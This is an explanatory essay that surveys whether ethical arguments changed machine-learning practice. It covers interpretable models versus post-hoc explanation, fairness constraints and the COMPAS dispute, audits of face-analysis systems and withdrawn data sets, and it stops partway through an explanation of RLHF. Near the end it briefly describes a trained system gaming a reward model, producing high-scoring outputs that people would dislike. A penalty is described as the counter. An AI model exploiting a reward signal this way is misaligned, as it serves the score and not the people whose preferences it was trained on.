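Interpretability, the largest topic among recent safety papers, is mainly the study of how neural networks work inside. An older proposal is to replace the network with an inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules, that people can follow from input to prediction. The usual alternative is post-hoc explanation, which keeps the black-box model and uses a separate technique to explain its predictions afterward. Switching to an interpretable model means giving up a technique, so researchers who switched because of possible harm would be a clear case of a safety argument changing a method.

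### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for switching comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University, and her argument has four steps:

1. People who make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, need to check how a model reached its prediction.
2. A post-hoc explanation doesn't let them check this, because it comes from a second model that only approximates the first.
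3. When the data consist of meaningful variables, such as age or number of arrests, a careful researcher can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as a black box.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models, unless someone has seriously tried to build one and failed.

An explanation that matched the black box in every case would be a complete model that could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users usually can't tell which cases those are.

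An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions while giving the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and accused it of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because variables correlated with race in the data, such as age and criminal history, could produce the same pattern.

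Checking matters partly because people make mistakes when they fill in forms. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person. If clerks entered each one correctly 99% of the time, only about 27% of the forms (0.99¹³⁰) would have no mistakes. COMPAS also doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see the calculation may not know that.

Rudin suggests that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make companies report how well interpretable methods did on the same task. But Rudin, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) that interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising, or where a person can check and correct the output.

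### A score and an explanation side by side

Rudin reproduces a score that estimates whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A program called RiskSLIM chose the items and their points from data, but anyone can add up the points by hand.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| At least two earlier arrests | 1 |
| A longer record of arrests | 1 more |
| An earlier arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
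| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

Totals from −1 to 4 mean risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. These figures fit the formula log(p / (1 − p)) = score − 1, so the score is a logistic regression with whole-number weights. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for age, which gives a total of 2 and a risk of 73.1%. If a clerk typed the age wrongly and the person is really 32, a judge or a defence lawyer could find the mistake in seconds and correct the total to 1 and the risk to 50%.

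Suppose a neural network also gives this person a risk of 73%, and someone explains the prediction with SHAP, a popular free program. SHAP divides the difference between a baseline prediction and this one among the variables. It adds the variables in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the prediction. The table shows two invented networks, with a 32-year-old who has never been arrested as the baseline.

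| Person | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 32, no earlier arrests | 41% | 41% |
| Aged 22, no earlier arrests | 57% | 41% |
| Aged 32, two earlier arrests | 57% | 41% |
| Aged 22, two earlier arrests | 73% | 73% |

In network A, youth and arrests each add 16 points. In network B, they add 32 points together but nothing separately. When SHAP adds youth to network B first, it assigns all 32 points to the arrests, and when it adds the arrests first, it assigns all 32 to youth. The average is 16 points each, so the 22-year-old with two arrests gets the same explanation from both networks. But if the person is actually 32 years old, network A gives a risk of 57% and network B gives 41%.

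Anyone with access to network B can enter a different age and see how the output changes, as a defender of post-hoc explanation could point out. But the user has to work out which inputs to change in every case, and a defendant facing a secret commercial model can't test it at all.

### The accuracy gap

Older comparisons mostly support Rudin's claim about accuracy. The statistician David Hand found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 tasks from drug research, where black boxes were more accurate than interpretable models, but only by a limited margin.

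On some tasks, interpretable models perform almost as well as black boxes. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine (EBM). This is a readable model built from curves, much like the newer one that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia data. In one comparison, the EBM scored 0.8430 and the best black box scored 0.8440. The EBM processed data from 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while that black box took more than 19 minutes.

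Broader tests now show a larger gap. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) chose 51 of 1,053 data sets from earlier research as the most representative of real prediction tasks on tables. It ranks methods with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means that a method should win on about 91% of data sets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the rankings as of late October 2026. Elo measures how often a method wins but not by how much, so the table also shows how far a method's error would fall, on average, if users switched to the best method for each data set.

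| Method | Type | Elo rating | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained neural network | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost | Many decision trees combined | 1,400 | 17% |
| EBM | Interpretable | 1,254 | 21% |
| Random forest | Many decision trees combined | 1,173 | 23% |
| Linear models | Interpretable | 988 | 34% |

The EBM does better than random forests and should beat CatBoost on about 30% of data sets. Rudin had these kinds of black box in mind in 2018, and her claim holds up fairly well against them. Pretrained networks, which learn from a huge number of other tables before being applied to a new one, came later. The best of them should beat the EBM on about 98% of data sets. An EBM is also harder to read than a five-item score, and the simpler linear models perform worse than the EBM.

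Rudin has a theoretical reason to expect small gaps. A limited amount of data usually fits many different models almost equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely one of them is simple. The heart-disease results are consistent with this, since very different methods scored almost the same. But where a new kind of network clearly beats everything else, fewer models come close to the best, so there is less reason to expect that one of them is simple.

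She also objects to testing methods on fixed data. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Her team gained much more by reading its models to find errors in the records and then correcting them. This is a good reason to build an interpretable model during a project, but not necessarily to use one at the end. A team could find the errors with a readable model, as happened with the asthma rule in the pneumonia study, and then train a black box on the corrected data.

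### Objections from science, images and language

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an approximate explanation can still teach scientists something. A biologist may care less about how a model works than about the disease it predicts. If an explanation suggests that a certain gene matters, the biologist can test the idea in an experiment, so the explanation can be useful even if it describes the model imperfectly. Oh accepts that general-purpose techniques can be unreliable and cites a proof that SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring a network's behaviour.

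Oh's defence depends on experiments that can catch a model's mistakes. A judge setting bail has no such test, and Oh limits the argument to scientific models that researchers can freely inspect. Rudin and Oh can therefore both be right about the uses each has in mind.

Another objection is that a readable model may not help its intended readers. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* also describes a study of public-policy decisions that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin. But the same study found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes.

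Interpretable models can also take more work. RiskSLIM builds a score by choosing a whole number between −10 and 10 for each variable, so even 20 variables give 21²⁰ possible scores. Rudin reports that clever search methods can solve such problems within minutes for a moderate number of variables. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce the smallest models took significantly longer to train. Rudin thinks the extra time is worth spending to avoid a flawed decision, but the person who spends it is often not the one the flaw would harm.

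Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group built a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The group reports that the network is about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was built from. People can see which parts the network matched, but not how it calculated their similarity, so the model is only partly interpretable.

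Even Rudin accepts that nobody knows how to build an interpretable replacement for language models. She co-wrote Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, which favors interpretable models where they are feasible but says that post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding language models. Her argument can still be a reason not to use a language model for bail decisions, but it doesn't give language researchers an alternative to build.

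### Who switched

Rudin says the New York project led her to work on interpretable models. She therefore seems to have changed direction more because of better results than because of fear of harm, although she later gave others the argument about harm.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. The team gave up no accuracy, because both kinds of model performed equally well on FICO's data. Rudin already favoured interpretable models, and the prize isn't evidence that any lender changed its method.

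The argument for interpretable models failed to change practice in the courts. Rudin and her colleagues produced a model with three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. She wrote in 2018 that such evidence had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary models. A company can't charge for three rules that anyone can copy, as it can for a secret formula. COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. Experts designed it without machine learning, so replacing it would have changed what courts buy more than how researchers work.

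For researchers in general, the evidence comes from reviews and a small survey. *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied a model to a practical problem, called it explainable or interpretable, and used a post-hoc technique. In 152 of them (81%), researchers did not evaluate the explanations at all, even though the review counted any scientific test, including a case study, as an evaluation. In 92 papers, researchers ran SHAP and did nothing further.

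The review can't show how many researchers chose interpretable models, because it included only papers that referred to SHAP or a similar program called LIME. It does show that many people who wanted an explainable model chose the option that required the least change. Someone who took Rudin's warning about wrong explanations seriously would at least have checked a few explanations, although researchers had no agreed way to do so.

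Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people who worked with explanations or interpretable models, about two-thirds of them in universities. Eighteen had used an inherently interpretable model in a recent project, and nine had used only such models. The survey is weak evidence about machine learning as a whole, because it was small and its respondents were already interested in the subject. The reported answers also don't show whether anyone had given up a black box.

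The same paper covers 617 papers about explainability or interpretability at three leading machine learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. A language model classified about 50% as mainly about models interpretable by construction and 25% as mainly about post-hoc explanation. Taken literally, these figures would mean that Rudin's view had prevailed among researchers who study the subject.

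There are good reasons not to take it literally. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only 25 of the language model's answers by hand, across 20 different questions, and agreed with 88% of them. The language model also classified only about 16% of papers as mainly about something other than neural networks. Many of the "interpretable" models must therefore be neural networks with some readable part, rather than rule lists or scores. Researchers seem to have modified the dominant method more often than they replaced it, as one would expect if benchmarks and shared software limit their choices. The subject is also small. At two other conferences in 2025, it accounted for 79 of 2,871 computer vision papers and 108 of 1,978 language papers.

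### DARPA, European law and convenient software

DARPA's August 2016 call for proposals for its explainable AI programme included a graph that showed more accurate methods as less explainable. Rudin points out that the graph had no data behind it and no numbers on its axes. She thinks belief in this trade-off has led many researchers not to try interpretable models. She also lists DARPA among her own funders, so the agency was not simply opposed to her approach.

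*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers on explainable AI up to the end of 2022. The number of papers grew steadily in computer science, and growth in other fields was fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. DARPA's funding could have contributed to the later growth, but probably not to the growth in 2016, because the programme was still inviting proposals that August. LIME also came out in 2016, so the programme probably didn't prompt it either.

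The timing fits European law somewhat better. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018. The regulation limits fully automated decisions about people, and many lawyers and researchers discussed whether it created a "right to an explanation". Rudin objects that the regulation requires at most an explanation, which a company can add to a black box, and does not clearly require the explanation to be accurate. The law may therefore have encouraged post-hoc explanation instead of interpretable models.

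Few researchers give the law as their reason. Only four of the 43 people in the survey said they wanted to comply with regulations. Most wanted to understand their data, increase trust or improve their model. Still, the law could have influenced them indirectly, by creating customers and grants for explainable AI. Lawmakers were responding to worries about automated decisions, so some of that influence may go back to an ethical argument.

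There is better direct evidence that convenience mattered. Among the 34 respondents who used post-hoc methods, 53% chose their technique because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Only 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Of the nine who used only interpretable models, five mentioned ease of use and six mentioned rigorous research. With so few respondents, the difference could be chance, though it fits the idea that the people who switched cared more about whether an explanation is correct.

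The argument for interpretable models does well on the timing test, because researchers had been making it since the 1990s, long before the growth in papers. The cost test has been hard to apply, because for years researchers could choose an interpretable model for tabular data and lose little or no accuracy. That has changed with the new pretrained networks. Someone who still chooses an EBM for a task where these networks do much better is giving up measurable accuracy and must have another reason, such as safety, speed or a legal requirement.

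### Research on what happens inside networks

Researchers who can't replace a neural network can try to find out how it works. In mechanistic interpretability, they trace the calculations inside a trained network and try to identify what each part does. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Researchers then look at the texts or images that activate each feature and try to give it a name, such as "French text" or "legal language".

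This research addresses the same worry as Rudin's, but it doesn't change the method, because developers can train the network exactly as they would have otherwise. It has also grown quickly. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that mechanistic interpretability was the main subject of 18% of the explainability papers they examined from NeurIPS in 2023, and 30% of those from ICLR, another leading conference, in 2025.

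Part of Rudin's objection still applies. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that approximates the original model, so its features may leave out or misdescribe something important. Moshkovitz and colleagues classify such tools as post-hoc methods and call for stricter tests of them, but they exempt research that mainly aims to understand networks scientifically. Oh similarly defends imperfect explanations that scientists can then test.

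AI companies have both safety and commercial reasons to fund interpretability research. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that opacity raises concerns about trust and safety and can also slow the development of reliable AI, citing *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company that sells AI would want reliable models even if it didn't fear disaster, so its spending on interpretability doesn't show which reason mattered more.

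Usefulness also affects which techniques these researchers keep. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering a model's behaviour. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and announced that it was giving the technique lower priority.

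## Fairness constraints and withdrawn data sets

Researchers who worry about biased decisions can keep a black-box model and add a fairness constraint, a mathematical condition on how the model may treat different groups. This is a smaller change than replacing the model. Some critics have asked for larger changes, such as giving up a popular data set or leaving a subject altogether.

### Demographic parity and equalized odds

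Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. D = 1 means that the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. *Demographic parity* requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

P is a probability, and the vertical bar means "among people with".

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, criticised this condition on two grounds. A bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. It also rules out even a perfect model if the groups repay at different rates. They proposed *equalized odds*, which compares only people who would behave the same way:

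P(D = 1 | G = a, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | G = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Under one fairness constraint, a lending model must approve the same share of applicants from each group who would repay, and the same share of those who would default. Deleting race or sex from the data does not guarantee either condition, because other information, such as a home address, may reveal them.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, of whom 60 in A and 40 in B would repay. A model approves 60 people in A and 40 in B, but in each group it approves ten who would default and refuses ten who would repay.

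The bank could reach demographic parity by refusing ten more people in A and approving ten more in B, choosing those closest to the cut-off. Suppose six of the ten in A would have repaid, but only four in B. The bank could reach equalized odds by changing its decision on just the four people closest to the cut-off in each group, if two in each group would repay.

| | Approvals (A, B) | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Approved people who repay | Wrong decisions |
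|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60, 40 | 83%, 75% | 25%, 17% | 83%, 75% | 40 |
| Demographic parity | 50, 50 | 73%, 85% | 15%, 27% | 88%, 68% | 44 |
| Equalized odds | 56, 44 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 86%, 73% | 40 |

Demographic parity leads to four more wrong decisions. It also gives repayers in B a better chance of a loan than repayers in A, which reverses the original gap. Equalized odds adds no wrong decisions here, because half of the people affected would repay and half would default. With real data, however, either condition can lower accuracy.

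Equalized odds also leaves a gap of 12 approvals. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) compares demographic parity with the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The original model fails this test, with a ratio of 67%, and the model with equalized odds narrowly fails it, at 79%.

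### The dispute over COMPAS

A news story made the choice between such definitions a public controversy. In 2016 ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that someone would reoffend, which it defined as a new arrest within two years. These are the main results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

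| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended, but had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the score was unbiased because it predicted equally well for both groups, as the third row suggests. Academic critics agreed with the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics. ProPublica stood by its findings.

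Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first two rows could hardly have matched if the third did. Her argument uses four quantities for each group. The base rate p is the share of people who reoffend, and PPV is the share of those with a high score who do. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high score, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who get a low one. They always satisfy this equation:

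FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a score had a positive predictive value of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, the equation would give a false positive rate of 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, whatever technique produced the score.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a more general version. If two groups have different base rates and nobody can predict perfectly, a score cannot meet two reasonable demands at once: that it mean the same thing for both groups, and that people who turn out to behave the same way get the same average score in each group. Aiming for approximate equality doesn't avoid the problem, and human judges face it too.

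The proof leaves open which demand matters more. A judge deciding on bail may care most that a score of 7 means the same risk for everyone, while a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance of wrongly getting a high score. The base rates are also disputable because they are based on arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same behaviour.

Research on fairness began before ProPublica's story about COMPAS. Hardt and colleagues cite technical work on discrimination from as early as 2008, and a White House report warned about it in 2014. But the story gave researchers a specific problem. Papers by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova appeared within about a year of the story, and both discuss the COMPAS dispute at the start. This is good evidence that an ethical accusation changed what some researchers studied.

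Convenience probably helped, because ProPublica published its data and anyone could test a fairness technique on a real and controversial case. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that one of the data's faults, a processing error, had raised the overall recorded rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%, but had barely affected the false positive and false negative rates at the centre of the dispute.

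The share of conference papers about ethics has been steady since 2020, but much of the work on race appears outside the main technical conferences. Silva found 254 papers focused on race, and 55% of them were at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers surveyed.

### Why lenders avoid the new techniques

Hardt and colleagues designed their technique to be easy to adopt. A bank keeps its trained model and sets a separate cut-off for each group. Other techniques retrain the model with different penalties for different mistakes, much as the pneumonia team did when it penalised dangerous errors more heavily. Both approaches need information about each person's group, which creates a legal problem in American lending.

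For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how lenders deal with discrimination. American law forbids lenders to base decisions on race, a practice lawyers call disparate treatment. Lenders have also had to avoid disparate impact, which occurs when a policy disadvantages one group without a business justification. Many lenders fear that using race to correct a disparate impact would count as disparate treatment.

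To reduce that risk, lenders often keep data on race away from the people who build their models. One engineer said modellers might learn they had to change a model but could not see the analysis that showed why. Another lender let its modellers use an automatic bias check but limited the number of runs, in case they used the results to work out demographic information. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law and think a careful review would often find the newer techniques acceptable.

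Most interviewees' companies used a simpler method, removing one variable at a time, retraining the model and checking whether the gap between groups shrank. One engineer called this "an old school method" that no longer works. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance. Another engineer's company had used a pair of competing neural networks to reduce bias and found this far more effective than removing variables. Some lenders therefore changed their methods to improve fairness, although they usually changed how they chose among finished models.

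Lenders rarely accepted worse performance in exchange for a fairer model. Some companies allowed no loss at all, and one interviewee recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders might let an ageing model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they would not accept the same loss to reduce discrimination.

Interviewees also spoke frankly about their employers' motives. A lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review", and others said inspections by regulators mattered more than lawsuits. Compliance staff may overstate the role of regulation, since their jobs exist because of it. But a supplier who also knew the insurance industry saw no regular bias testing there and thought insurers would not start unless required to.

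Moral persuasion had a smaller role. One lawyer described asking colleagues whether they would want their grandmothers to know what the company was doing. Some employees quit, partly in frustration at how little they could change. The ethical argument influenced lenders mainly by helping to persuade Congress to pass the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. That law then changed how lenders test and choose models.

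Outside lending, many developers have neither the legal pressure nor a dedicated team. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy, and practitioners often ranked fairness below performance, deadlines and missing features. When they did address it, they tended to clean their data or balance the number of examples from each group. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 267 practitioners, which similarly found that they focused on collecting better data, while academics focused on correcting algorithms.

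In April 2026, after Black and colleagues had finished their interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from its lending rules (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026), with an effective date of 21 July (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). This change offers a way to tell persuasion from compliance, because a lender that still looks for less discriminatory models may do so because its staff believe in it.

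A lender that continues may also be protecting itself from lawsuits. Courts have consistently held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, regardless of the CFPB's rules. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules of their own, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted years of lawsuits. If lenders stopped despite these risks, that would be more telling, because it would suggest that federal inspections had been their main reason.

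### The Gender Shades audits

Critics can also pressure companies directly. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but about 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

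Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that were not in the first audit.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in that audit, could have read the same paper, but in August their programs made about as many mistakes as the other three had made before their updates. This suggests that public embarrassment mattered more than the paper's argument.

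The comparison isn't conclusive. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos with these photographs before, so they might have improved from an even worse starting point. The first audit also gave the three companies a precise measurement of their faults, which would have been useful to them even without bad publicity. Because the second audit used the same photographs, a company could also have tuned its program to that test.

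The three companies did not have to sacrifice performance. Their overall error rates fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, an improvement any company selling face analysis would want. Microsoft said in June 2018 that it had expanded its training data and improved its classifier, so it had kept the basic technique. The audit probably helped mainly by showing companies a fault that average scores had hidden. They might eventually have fixed the fault without the audit, but there is little reason to think all three would have done so in the same few months.

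### Data sets that stayed in use

Some people object to face recognition itself, or to researchers collecting faces without permission, and a more accurate program does not satisfy them. In 2019 an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace drew attention to several data sets with these problems, including MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's large collection of faces, and DukeMTMC, a set of videos of people on Duke University's campus. The creators withdrew both that April.

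To examine what happened next, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, collected papers that cited these two data sets, a third called Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), or any of their known derivatives (data sets and models built from them). One of the team then read a sample of 946 and recorded which data each paper had used.

In the sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. The sample covered about a fifth of the papers on each, so the full counts were probably around 270 and 365. Some of these projects must have begun before the withdrawals, but anyone who took the objections seriously could still have changed data sets or explained their choice. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and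 Narayanan had found at least 135 papers published after June 2019 that used the Duke data. They called the removal "only a cosmetic response to ethical concerns".

Researchers could easily keep using withdrawn data sets because copies were still available. At least 116 of the 135 papers used a derived data set, such as DukeMTMC-ReID, which anyone could still download. It consists of cropped images for recognising the same person on different cameras, an application that critics associate with surveillance. Copies of MS-Celeb-1M also remained online, along with 20 collections of models trained on it. Researchers have another reason to keep using a standard data set, because without it they can't compare their results directly with earlier papers.

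Researchers may also not have known that they should stop using the withdrawn data sets, since neither Microsoft nor DukeMTMC's creators clearly said so. Microsoft told journalists that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the terms of the project's ethics approval, but not through the data set's official channels. People also go on citing retracted papers, partly because they don't know about the retraction.

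The DukeMTMC case involved two objections. The first was about the treatment of research subjects, because the team had recorded people outdoors and shared the videos without protection, contrary to its approval. The second was a safety argument that others would use the data for surveillance. The apology concerned the first, so the withdrawal is weaker evidence for the influence of safety arguments than it may appear. Microsoft acted within days of a second critical report, and Peng and colleagues reasonably treat that as a response to criticism. Microsoft also gave up little if the challenge really was over.

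Licences did not restrain people much either. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 21 collections of trained models, of which only three carried the same restriction and 18 had licences that permitted commercial use. In online discussions, developers said people generally assumed that a licence on data did not cover models trained on it, because it would be very inconvenient if it did.

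Companies also began to use LFW to advertise their products. Three of the 38 results on its website from before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 its managers added a warning against using it to show that a product was fit for sale, partly because it included too few people from some groups. Peng and colleagues think research on unequal error rates, including *Gender Shades*, may have contributed to the warning. It had no legal force, and four companies were still advertising their LFW scores.

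In the same year, the managers of ImageNet removed offensive labels from its pictures of people after researchers publicised them. The labels had been there for about a decade. Peng and colleagues suggest that they were finally removed because the public had become more concerned, ethical standards for researchers had changed and critical papers had become easier to publish. If they are right, the argument against the labels was about as strong in 2009 but had no effect until incentives changed.

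Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen have argued that removing data sets also has a disadvantage, because people need access to old ones to study the systems built on them. Peng and colleagues recommend that creators state clearly when and why a data set is withdrawn, and that conferences require authors to check whether the data sets they use have been withdrawn. Conferences that already review papers for ethics could enforce such a rule fairly easily, and it would reach researchers who had never heard the original objections to the data.

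### Redmon's refusal and research on surveillance

Joseph Redmon faced a similar problem when he gave up computer vision, because YOLO was already public and stayed in use without him. He had also had closer ties to the military than most critics. In a footnote to the 2018 report where he raised his concerns, he disclosed that the US Office of Naval Research and Google were funding him. By quitting, he also turned away from the kind of funders who had supported his work.

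Computer vision, the subject he left, has close links to surveillance. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature*, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri and colleagues studied more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025), the number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. The team read 100 randomly selected papers and patents, and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people.

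These figures need some caution. The number of papers rose fivefold, but their share rose less because the conference also grew over those decades. Extracting data about people also includes harmless uses, such as a car detecting pedestrians. And a patent shows what someone else planned to do with a technique, which its inventor may never have intended, so the study is much better evidence of how vision research is used than of what vision researchers want.

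Kalluri and colleagues argue that the field's language hides these uses. Papers often call people "objects", which team member Myra Cheng said makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences (404 Media, *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*). Many researchers would reply that "object detection" is the name for finding anything in a picture. Either way, researchers can publish work on detecting objects without discussing whom it might be used to watch.

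The data end in 2020, so they cannot show whether Redmon's example changed anything afterwards. They do show that research useful for surveillance had grown for decades despite objections. Few of the AI researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed strongly opposed work on surveillance tools, so anyone who refused such work could expect others to be willing to do it.

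## Reward models learned from human judgments

Unlike Redmon, who gave up a technique because of his worries, some researchers responded to theirs by developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later became a standard part of training chatbots. RLHF is the strongest candidate for a case where a safety argument changed how the whole field works, but it is a difficult case because the technique also made language models much easier to sell.

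### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, called reward. A programmer normally writes the rule that sets the reward. This is easy for a video game, which already keeps score, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for a good summary or a well-scrambled egg. RLHF replaces the rule with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of several outputs people would prefer. Researchers build and use it in three steps:

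1. The system produces two or more outputs for the same task, and a person picks the best one.
2. Researchers train the reward model to give higher scores to the outputs that people picked.
3. They train the system by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score as the reward.

They can then repeat the steps, so that people also judge what the improved system produces.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned scores into predictions with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952:

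P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two outputs. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference r(A) − r(B). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores 1 higher than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. If A scores 2 higher, it is about 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way on a different scale.

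In the second step, the program changes the scores to make people's actual choices more probable. Its error on each choice is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the output the person picked. If A scores 1 higher than B and the person picks A, the error is 0.31. If the person picks B, the error is 1.31, and the program moves the two scores closer together.

A reward model is only reliable for outputs similar to those that people have judged. Intensive training against it can therefore produce strange outputs that get high scores and that people would hate. Researchers reduce this risk by subtracting a penalty when the system moves away from its starting point:

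R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y) / ρ(y))

ρ(y) is the probability that the starting model would produce output y, π(y) is the probability that the trained model does, and β sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose β is 0.2, and the trained model gives a bizarre answer 1,000 times as often as the starting model would. If the answer scores 3, the penalty is 0.2 × 6.9, or about 1.4, which leaves 1.6. An ordinary answer that scores 2, and that both models give equally often, keeps all of its 2 and wins.

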